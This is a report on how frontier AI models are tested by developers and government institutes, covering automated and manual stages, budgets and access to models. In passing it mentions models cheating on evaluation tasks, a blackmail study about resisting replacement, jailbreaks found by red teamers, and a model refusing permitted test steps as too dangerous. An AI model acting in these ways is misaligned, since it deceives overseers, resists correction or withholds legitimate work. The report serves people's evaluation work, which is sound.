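# How AI companies and government safety institutes divide model testing between automated tools and human teams

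## What testing a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that develops it tests it before release and often again afterwards, as do some government institutes and private groups. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, for weak safeguards (the training and filters that should stop users from getting harmful help) and for unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a task. Software now carries out and scores most test runs. People design the tests, probe models by hand, read a fraction of the records and decide what the results mean. How much to trust a result depends partly on which of these jobs people did, and published accounts often don't make that clear.

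### Who tests, and when

If a model is tested before release, the developer can still respond to the results by adding safeguards, limiting access or delaying the release. Later tests matter because the product keeps changing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of the institute's methods, gives examples: a developer connects the model to web search or lets customers train it further, or an outsider publishes software that makes the same model more capable.

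The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that tests frontier models. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Both institutes work by agreement with developers. In May 2026 the American centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before public release. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains, because testers learn little about what a model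 could answer if it refuses every dangerous question.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also test models, and developers hire commercial firms for particular jobs such as red teaming. The main argument for using outsiders is that developers have a conflict of interest, because a company that tests its own product also chooses which risks to test for. Outsiders do not certify models, however. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote as heads of the British institute that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and in 2024 the institute considered the science too young for certification.

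### The main kinds of test

An automated evaluation is a test that software runs and scores with no person involved in each run. For example, a program sends a model several hundred chemistry questions and marks the answers against a key. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, UK AISI's first official description of such tests, called them "broad but shallow" and said they should point experts towards what deserved a closer look. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that they also suit organisations short of time, expertise or money, but that they cannot meet every objective.

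An agent evaluation is an automated test in which the model uses tools to work through a multi-step task. A common example from cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge, where the model gets a command line and must break into a simulated computer to find a hidden string of characters.

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability, and in expert red teaming specialists do this by hand. UK AISI's specialists, for instance, search for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safety rules in general and not just for one question. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours across model generations. Specialists can examine a problem in depth, but they test few cases, and UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that its red teamers usually tried each scenario only once.

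A human uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task compared with existing tools. Typically, one group of novices plans a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help and another group does so with an internet search. These studies are too slow to run for every risk, but they help evaluators work out what level of model ability should worry them, which faster tests cannot do on their own.

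An automated behavioural audit tests how a model behaves more than what it can do. One model converses with the tested model in invented scenarios, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The first model might play a manager who presses the tested model, over several messages, to hide a safety fault from customers. Researchers also build such scenarios by hand, so someone can explain why each detail is there. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a researcher named Lynch describes how the team behind Anthropic's blackmail study removed a model's options until the harmful act was the best one left, though the model could always have accepted being replaced.

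### One test in six stages

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide whose contributors include staff of UK AISI, the American centre and METR, gives an example of how automated tools and human teams divide the work. The evaluators in the example wanted to know how good a model was at tasks relevant to hacking.

Testing starts with choosing which risk to test for, and people do almost all of this work. UK AISI calls its version risk modelling. Its staff map the ways an ability could lead to real harm, often using sensitive information about who might try to cause it. The rest of the test depends on the attacker they have in mind. If the concern is an inexperienced person, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them. If it is a well-funded group, a test that allows too little time or effort will make the model look safer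 than it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators write down the link between attacker and test effort in advance, so that the threat determines the effort rather than the schedule.

Next, someone has to write the task or borrow one. The evaluators in the example used Cybench, an existing set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Borrowing takes less work, but the puzzles or their solutions may have been in the model's training data. *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends inspecting items by hand where possible and keeping questions or answers private. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the British and American governments. Writing new open-ended questions is harder, because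 a specialist has to find a question with a clearly right answer and then spell out what a full or partial answer contains.

In the third stage, elicitation, evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do. They rewrite the prompts, change the model's settings, train it further, get round its safeguards, or wrap it in extra software (a "scaffold") that lets it use tools and retry after errors. Software can do some of this, since one language model can rewrite prompts for another. Evaluators still have to judge when to stop, and UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

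Evaluators can underestimate a model's abilities if they do too little elicitation, and they can overestimate them if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring. The NAAIMES rule of thumb is to tune on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and report results only on the rest. On a set of 40 challenges, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the reported score.

Software does nearly all the work of running the test. In the Cybench example, a program gave the model a Linux machine, a command shell and the Python programming language, and ran it on each challenge ten times, for 400 runs in all. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, with no time limit. Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, tool use and any visible reasoning. In this example, the transcript shows each command the model typed, what came back, and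 the flag it submitted. People decide beforehand what the model may access, including whether it gets the open internet. They also try a few small runs first, since a broken tool can spoil hundreds of runs without showing up in the average score.

Scoring took no judgement in this case, because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. Open-ended answers do require judgement, and the scorer is often an autograder, a language model that marks another model's answers against a written rubric. It might read an explanation of a laboratory method and award a mark for each step that a biologist listed as essential. UK AISI calibrates its autograders against marks from human experts. Such checks are worthwhile because, as Dubois and colleagues warn, grading models can favour longer answers and answers from models similar to themselves. NAAIMES also objects that once an organisation has decided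 to automate scoring, it tends to drift towards testing whatever a machine can score.

In the last stage, evaluators read and judge the results. The model in the example did unexpectedly badly. Researchers read some transcripts and found that it had refused key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway, so the score partly measured willingness rather than skill. A keyword search for refusals missed those with less obvious wording. To find such patterns, evaluators use an LLM monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and flags runs or actions for attention. The monitor in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, for example, labelled each point it detected in a cyber test where a model broke the rules of the task. Staff tested the monitor against cheating that people had already found, but they still treat its counts as a minimum.

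Someone then has to judge whether the result matters by comparing it with what human experts or earlier models achieved on the same tasks, and by going back to the route to harm that prompted the test. Under UK AISI's scheme, a worrying result from quick automated tests also leads to slower, more manual testing of the model. The NAAIMES guide to automated evaluation explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, which suggests that automation stops before that step.

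### Three meanings of "automated"

Published accounts use "automated" for at least three arrangements, often without specifying which. Software may run the test by sending the questions or operating the simulated computer, it may score the test, or it may invent the scenario or attack. Under the NAAIMES definition, which concerns only scoring, an evaluation is automated if no person judges whether each individual answer is correct. A set of questions that a program sends out and experts mark by hand is therefore not automated, though a developer could reasonably describe it that way.

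| Test | Who runs it | Who scores it | Who invents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set with expert marking | Software | People | People |
| Question set with an autograder | Software | Software, using people's rubric | People |
| Capture-the-flag agent evaluation | Software | Software | People |
| Expert red teaming | People | Usually people | People |
| Automated behavioural audit | Software | Software | Largely software, within people's instructions |

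The phrase "automated red teaming" needs the most care because it can refer to different kinds of test. It can mean replaying a stored list of forbidden requests to see whether the model refuses them, which finds only weaknesses somebody has already thought of. It can also mean using a model to compose new attacks. This may reveal unexpected weaknesses, but it may also produce scenarios so odd that a failure in them means little, and people may not have reviewed any of them before the score appears.

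### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody outside the testing organisations can watch this work, so the public relies on documents, most of them written by the testers. The simplest evidence is official figures for staff, budgets and models tested. Each institute decides for itself what counts as one evaluation, and the figures do not measure how thorough the testing was. Written procedures are more detailed, but they describe what testers intend to do. UK AISI called its own scheme a work in progress and an "ideal end state".

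System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, come closest to describing actual tests, but the developers are reporting their own results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, shows that a reader checking a test would need to know which threat it relates to, who wrote the rubric and their qualifications, which model did the grading, and how human experts performed on the same items. If a card omits these details, the score is hard to interpret even if the developer reported it honestly.

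Controlled comparisons between automated and human testers give the most direct evidence on how to divide the work, but their samples tend to be small, and the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear. Transcript reviews show how a model got its score, but only for the transcripts that someone chose to read. Incident reports can be very candid, but they are written after the fact, usually by the organisation whose test went wrong. For example, UK AISI described how its security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems on 28 July 2026.

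Outside assessments should correct for some of this, but developers control what outsiders can see, and outsiders aren't always free to publish what they find. Ilott and Leung said they held back results that contained sensitive material. The US government's work on testing has become harder to follow. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models the month before but had not released it.

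## Staff, budgets and numbers of models tested at government institutes

Official figures give a rough idea of the size of the British and American testing bodies and how much they have tested. However, UK AISI counts models, while its American counterpart, CAISI, counts evaluations, and one model can go through several evaluations.

### Models and evaluations counted so far

UK AISI published its first total in November 2024, when Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. The 16 probably include models that were already on sale, since the institute regularly tests those too. Thirteen months later, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, gave a cumulative total of more than 30 in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) and wrote that the institute had tested more systems than ever before. The totals are too imprecise to confirm or contradict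 this. They imply at least 15 new models in about 13 months, roughly the first year's pace, but "more than 30" could mean 31 or 39.

The figure had not changed by July 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) again reported "more than 30" models in its annual report for the year to 31 March. The institute was still testing models, however. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister said it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The true total is therefore higher than the official one, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

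The American centre is reported to have carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. This figure needs more caution than the British totals, because CIO Dive, a trade publication, left it out of its coverage of the testing agreements the centre announced that month. In late November, the centre's official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also gave no evaluation total, headcount or budget. Anyone looking for later figures has to search under both the centre's old and new names. The new name probably follows from a presidential order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

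Even if the figure of 40 is accurate, it isn't comparable with the British 30. Testing one model's hacking skill and its knowledge of chemistry might count as two evaluations in the American figure and one model in the British one. The totals can't be added together either, because both countries may have counted the several joint testing exercises with the US government that Ilott and Leung described. The American total may also include models that the centre could test without the developer's permission. In 2026, for example, it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run.

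Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the free software that UK AISI wrote for running evaluations. Much the same test can therefore be run in several countries and counted in each one's total.

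### Staff and money

UK AISI advertises more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. DSIT gave the same staff figure in July 2026. The figure leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams, which the institute lists separately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, costed the work of the American centre in 2026. It assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it described as in line with organisations such as UK AISI. That ratio implies roughly 10 to 17 support workers for 100 technical staff, not counting policy staff.

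The £66 million presumably has to pay for much more than model testing. Beaumont's list of the institute's work in 2025 included grants to outside researchers, free software for other testers, crisis exercises for government departments and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. According to an opinion column in Mint, the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. The two figures are compatible if the £240 million covers several years, since it would last just over three and a half years at £66 million a year. Computer Weekly reported that a minister said in July 2026 that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so later spending will probably appear in different accounts.

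The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. The comparison is roughly right, since the British budget of £66 million is about $87 million at the December 2026 exchange rate. But the $10 million is only what Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026. IFP puts the total for that year at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre could spread over 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so $10 million may now be the right figure.

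For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million for the centre: an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money. This is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests, though a developer may prefer a competent federal tester to the alternatives.

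CAISI does not publish its headcount, but its budget limits how many people it can employ. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42 if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors, so the real number is presumably lower.

CAISI probably has fewer than 30 staff, so every departure matters. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA about a report in The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Supporters of closer ties with the White House think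 this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that political staff could alter or tone down its findings.

### What the American centre's tasks would cost

IFP estimated the cost of everything the Trump administration wants the centre to do. It took the tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary's announcement of the centre's new role that June, and sorted them into four kinds of work. To estimate how many people each kind would need, it spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. The $350,000 cost per person is a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. IFP then added support staff and 10 per cent for overheads. To that total it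 added 10 per cent for contracts and 8 per cent for computing.

A centre that could carry out all its tasks would cost an estimated $84 million a year. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have to drop many secondary tasks and would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The president's 2027 budget request would pay for roughly this version.

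| Work in the $84 million version | Yearly cost | People this would pay for at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | about 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | about 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | about 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | about 29 |
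| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32 million | not separated |

Computing accounts for less than $6 million of the $84 million in the costing, and most of the rest pays for people. Developing tests and standards takes nearly twice as much money as running tests and monitoring the field. Even when software runs the tests, IFP expects evaluators to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

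The $84 million figure is best treated as a rough estimate. IFP wants Congress to spend more on the centre, and the tasks it priced are non-binding recommendations. IFP also acknowledges that using one flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It says its total is on par with peer organisations, but this is weak support because it had already used staffing at those organisations to check its estimates.

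Recent evidence suggests that IFP is wrong to expect most tests, once built, to run for many years before they need major updates. On that assumption, the centre could hire engineers early and move them to other work later. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. In December 2026, OpenAI's new model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If other tests become too easy as quickly, an institute would need to keep its test builders permanently, and staying useful would cost more than IFP estimated.

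### Why the ratio of models to staff misleads

Dividing models tested by staff understates how quickly UK AISI tests models. The ratio is about one model for every three technical employees over two years. However, the headcount is recent, and the model total goes back to the institute's beginnings, when it had fewer people. Many of the staff also spent their time on research, software or advice to ministers, which does not add to the total.

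A bigger problem is that evaluations have no standard size. A two-day benchmark run and a month of expert work can each add one to the count. Zero Energy shows how little the count reflects effort. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, so all 12 attempts would have cost around $2,000, but the network had taken five months to build. Running time alone would suggest a day or two of work, and dividing the count by staff would credit each person with the same tiny fraction of a model, whether they had built the network or started the runs.

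The number of models tested also doesn't reflect what testers found. UK AISI's experts spent part of 2025 testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards from end to end, and Beaumont reported that they uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build a universal jailbreak. That work adds at most a few models to the total, as many as an automated program would add by sending several hundred stored questions to the same models and finding nothing.

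An institute judged by how many models it tests for its budget would have a reason to run more short automated tests and fewer long ones. So far neither government seems to judge its institute this way, but both institutes include the totals in their public statements, and newspapers and think tanks compare their budgets. It would be more informative to publish, for each model, which version the testers had, how many days they had it and how many hours specialists spent on it. The public could then see whether "tested" meant a quick look or a serious attempt to find problems.

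### The pace of releases

UK AISI's published totals work out at a little over one model tested a month. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched at least four models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

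This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. September was a busy month, and developers often release a family of related models, so an institute might reasonably test the strongest one closely and the others lightly. Ilott and Leung also said that the institute could run several testing exercises at once. But the four launches don't include any by Google, xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers, or updates to models already on sale.

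Running more tests at once helps only if the tests are still hard enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same autumn, while Zero Energy alone took five months to build. GPT-6 Astra had also broken into the network on every run that it finished, though more slowly and at greater cost, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. UK AISI could therefore still rank the models, but it could no longer say how much further the best of them might go. The institute described its published results as a minimum and said that the models' abilities probably exceeded them. Solving that problem would have required someone to build a harder network, because more automated runs on the same one would not have helped.

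### Access to models in 2026

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to demand one, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The government once planned to change the law. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung described its plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it more power and independence. Two years later, the institute still relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

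The American centre's agreements are voluntary too. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added three more developers, for a total of five. CIO Dive reported that the terms now reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, and that the centre can continue to assess models after release.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that the institute had been able to test its predecessor, Mythos 5, and ITPro described the decision as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the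 US access to the model, but that his own staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials nevertheless told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

Later that month Politico reported a broader restriction. Its sources said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers were American. If so, either the American review of GPT-6 Astra finished early enough for UK AISI to test it before release, or the US government had not applied the policy consistently. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the request and had received no reply when it published.

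Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not name all of them, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Public knowledge of the dispute therefore comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the best evidence that it ended is Narayan's partial confirmation. Narayan said that a country that relies on other people's technology should be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

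A 17-day gap matters because a test before release has a deadline. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so if the institute had not already seen the model, it got access after customers did. In that case, it could still warn the government about what the model could do, but it was too late to give Anthropic a reason to delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards first. The dispute also came when the institute had less capacity than usual, because it had paused its own riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

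UK AISI has more than eight times CAISI's budget, but the American government can ask developers to let its own agencies review models first. Other American agencies also take part in these reviews and may have more staff than CAISI. Still, if UK AISI has to wait for an American review to finish, the speed of a small centre with no leader could determine how much time UK AISI has left before a launch, and extra money for UK AISI would not fix this.

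Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of commercial evaluators and lead research into neglected subjects, such as how to trace AI agents' actions. That would make it less vulnerable to a US government decision and free some of its staff. But commercial evaluators, like the institute, can't compel a developer to share an unreleased model, and they would have less to offer in return than a government with its own intelligence agencies.

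For now, UK AISI still gets early access to at least some models. OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute published its findings about two weeks after the model went on sale. It had tested the model without the public version's protections against cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it had added stricter safeguards for the launch.

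## How institutes split a testing exercise into automated and manual stages

An institute that gets an unreleased model shortly before launch does not have time to run all its tests. UK AISI therefore starts with quick automated tests and saves most of its experts' time for models that look worrying. It outlined this approach in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers and could not evaluate every released model, and turned it into a three-tier scheme in October 2024.

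### The three tiers

| Tier | Work | When UK AISI would use it | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many subjects | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days for the tests, one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, a close look at some successes and failures, some expert red teaming | When Tier 1 results suggest a relevant increase in ability over the previous best models | One to two weeks |
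| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | After a large jump in ability or worrying Tier 2 findings | Several weeks |

UK AISI was still piloting the scheme and described it as an ideal to work towards, so the institute may have handled particular models differently from the plan in the table.

In a hypothetical example, a new model answers 60 per cent of a set of microbiology questions correctly, and the best earlier model answered 45 per cent. That would be a reason to move to Tier 2, where specialists would rewrite the prompts to suit this model, question it themselves, and read some of its answers to see whether it had become better at solving laboratory problems or only at recalling facts. If the improvement still looked real and dangerous, biologists would spend several weeks probing the model in Tier 3, and the institute might also run a human uplift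 study.

Tier 1 tests finish within days, but the whole process takes up to two weeks because staff have to check the results and write them up. UK AISI also considers Tier 1 results inaccurate and advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. If a model stops at Tier 1, the institute knows only that quick tests found nothing alarming, and the model may still have a dangerous ability.

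UK AISI did not publish a score that would move a model up a tier. Its long-term aim was to link each dangerous ability to a set of tests and decide in advance which results would be too high. Without such thresholds, staff have to judge whether an increase matters. They can judge this better if a test gives partial credit or splits a hard task into steps, because knowing that a model completed eight steps out of ten gives them more warning than knowing only that it failed.

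The rule for moving up a tier may also overlook models that score badly for reasons other than a lack of ability. UK AISI wrote that "concerning or surprising findings" would lead to more intensive tests. An unexpectedly low score is surprising, but the definition of Tier 2 mentions only an increase in ability. In the hacking test that Dubois and colleagues used as an example, the model scored badly partly because it refused key steps. Testers looking only for increases would have stopped testing that model after Tier 1.

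### Whether quick tests can replace slow ones

UK AISI left open how far lower-tier test results can replace higher-tier ones. Replacing them would save weeks of expert time, but UK AISI said quick tests might miss a dangerous ability or be so easy that a model could pass them without being dangerous.

The scheme makes it hard to find out how often Tier 1 misses something, because UK AISI normally moves a model up to slower tests only if something looks worrying. Medical researchers face the same problem when only patients with a positive screening result go on to have a more accurate test. They learn how many alarms were false, but not how many cases the screening missed. UK AISI could solve this by randomly choosing a few models that looked harmless in Tier 1 and giving them the slower tests anyway.

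Later work suggests that quick tests can miss much of what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2025, cites research showing that good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. Tier 1 leaves out the manual part of elicitation.

The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that agents show more ability when testers let them use more computing power, according to a summary in *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's posts. The higher limits also changed how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Working with the company Irregular, the institute found that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking tasks.

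The number of attempts also affects whether a test finds an ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI staff explained that pass rates are the main statistic the institute reports from pre-release tests. They often count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a fixed number of attempts. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. A test with few attempts could therefore miss an ability that a patient attacker could use.

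UK AISI has since released optstop, software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing power, but a precise score can still be too low. A model that refuses every dangerous step would get a very stable low score, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out that refusals caused it.

### What UK AISI seems to do now

It is unclear how closely the institute still follows the tiers. They do not appear in the summaries in its list of updates, which run to late October 2026. The best evidence of current practice is the institute's work with particular models.

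The strongest models probably get intensive testing whatever the quick tests show. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including versions of Claude and Gemini. Its staff probably couldn't have done this if they had red teamed only a few exceptional models. The 2024 rules might produce the same result, since an increase in ability triggers Tier 2 and developers usually release a new flagship model because it is better than the last one. In that case, the tiers mainly save time on smaller models and minor updates.

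Automated tests have also become much longer. One of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, The New York Times reported. A model can attempt it without human help, so the test is automated, but it is far more demanding than a set of questions.

The institute can also publish quickly. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The tests may have taken longer than six days, because the institute may have had the model before the announcement.

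### Preparing before the model arrives

UK AISI can work quickly partly because it does much of the work in advance. It said in its first-year review that building its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours. The stated length of each tier does not include this time.

The institute also writes its test plans before it gets the model. Staff describe the risk they are testing for, the tasks, the scoring method, the comparison with humans or earlier models, and their approach to elicitation. They draft the report too, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can comment before the deadline, and the directors don't have to approve a new experiment while a developer is waiting. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because they can work these out only once they have the model.

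UK AISI compares this with preregistration, in which scientists record their plans before collecting data so that they can't adjust the analysis to get the result they want. Approving plans early protects against this to some extent. However, scientists usually preregister publicly, while UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. Outsiders therefore can't check whether staff followed the plan. A draft report could also make staff less alert to unexpected behaviour, although the institute hasn't reported this happening.

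*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how they wrote and tested question sets at UK AISI. People or AI systems answer the draft questions, and staff then revise the questions and the marking guidance. They usually repeat this two or three times. If markers find an answer hard to grade, the guidance is usually unclear.

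An autograder then marks most of the answers, but human experts check its marking on a small sample. When UK AISI tests a model that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts, often with PhDs in the subject, typically mark 50 of its answers for each question set. The institute repeats the check because an autograder that marks a weak model's answers well may misjudge a stronger model's. On finished question sets, autograders and experts have usually agreed closely.

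The institute typically collects five answers to each question, so ten sets of 300 questions would produce 15,000 answers. If marking took five minutes per answer, experts would need 1,250 hours to mark them all, but only about 42 hours, or roughly one working week, to mark 50 from each set. However, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the autograder's error rate. If experts disagreed with the autograder on 5 of the 50 answers from one set, the true rate could be between about 3 and 22 per cent.

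Staff also have to decide how much elicitation to do on each model, because methods that work on one model may fail on another. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, staff spend more time on a model if it comes from an unfamiliar developer or if early results suggest it could beat the previous best. In 2025 the institute gave its teams a shared elicitation checklist. It calls for running a small pilot first, fixing obvious failures, and reporting methods that didn't help as well as those that did, so other teams don't waste time on the unhelpful ones.

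Testers can also gain time by testing an earlier version of the model. In 2024 UK AISI was considering whether to do most of its testing on such "proxy" models, which developers can provide sooner. It has since tested at least one, a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 described in a November 2025 post. However, the developer may keep training the model after the tests, which could change its abilities or safeguards. Nobody has settled how similar the two versions need to be, so testers would need to repeat some tests on the final version.

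### A worked example of testing capacity

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from UK AISI. An institute with four testing teams has 4 × 13 = 52 team-weeks available in a 13-week quarter. Developers release twelve models, and each gets a Tier 1 test that takes one team two weeks, which uses 24 team-weeks. Six of the models look worrying enough for two weeks of Tier 2 testing, which uses another 12. The remaining 16 team-weeks are enough to give four models four weeks of Tier 3 testing each.

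This plan works only if Tier 1 identifies the right models. Suppose one of the six models that stopped at Tier 1 is dangerous. If nobody notices, the schedule looks just as successful. If someone discovers the mistake during the quarter, the model needs both Tier 2 and Tier 3 tests, but the institute has no spare time. It now has five models that need Tier 3 tests and time for only three.

| Plan | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Team-weeks used |
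|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 12 models, 24 weeks | 6 models, 12 weeks | 4 models, 16 weeks | 52 |
| Institute discovers one missed model | 12 models, 24 weeks | 7 models, 14 weeks | 3 models, 12 weeks | 50 |
| Every model gets Tier 2 | 12 models, 24 weeks | 12 models, 24 weeks | 1 model, 4 weeks | 52 |
| Every model gets Tier 2, and Tier 1 takes one week | 12 models, 12 weeks | 12 models, 24 weeks | 4 models, 16 weeks | 52 |

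Tier 1 can be fairly reliable and still often miss models. If four of the twelve models need deep testing and Tier 1 has a 90 per cent chance of flagging each one, the chance of flagging all four is 0.9 to the power of four, or about 66 per cent. The institute would miss at least one of the four in about a third of quarters.

Giving every model a Tier 2 test would protect against this, but it would leave time for only one Tier 3 test. The institute could instead pick two of the six cleared models at random and give them Tier 2 tests, which would take four team-weeks, the same as one Tier 3 test. If one of the six is dangerous and Tier 2 testing would reveal it, the institute has a one-in-three chance of finding it. Over several quarters, these random checks would also show how often Tier 1 misses something.

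If better automation cut Tier 1 from two weeks to one, which is within the range UK AISI gave, every model could get a Tier 2 test and four could still get Tier 3 tests, as the last row of the table shows. The tests already finish in a few days, so the institute would have to save most of that week on checking results and writing reports.

Real schedules are less orderly because staff have other work and releases often come close together. In this example, testing a model in all three tiers in order would take eight weeks, which could easily be longer than the time before its launch. If everyone expects a model to be powerful, it makes more sense to start the slow tests immediately than to wait for the results of the quick ones.

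### The software behind the tests

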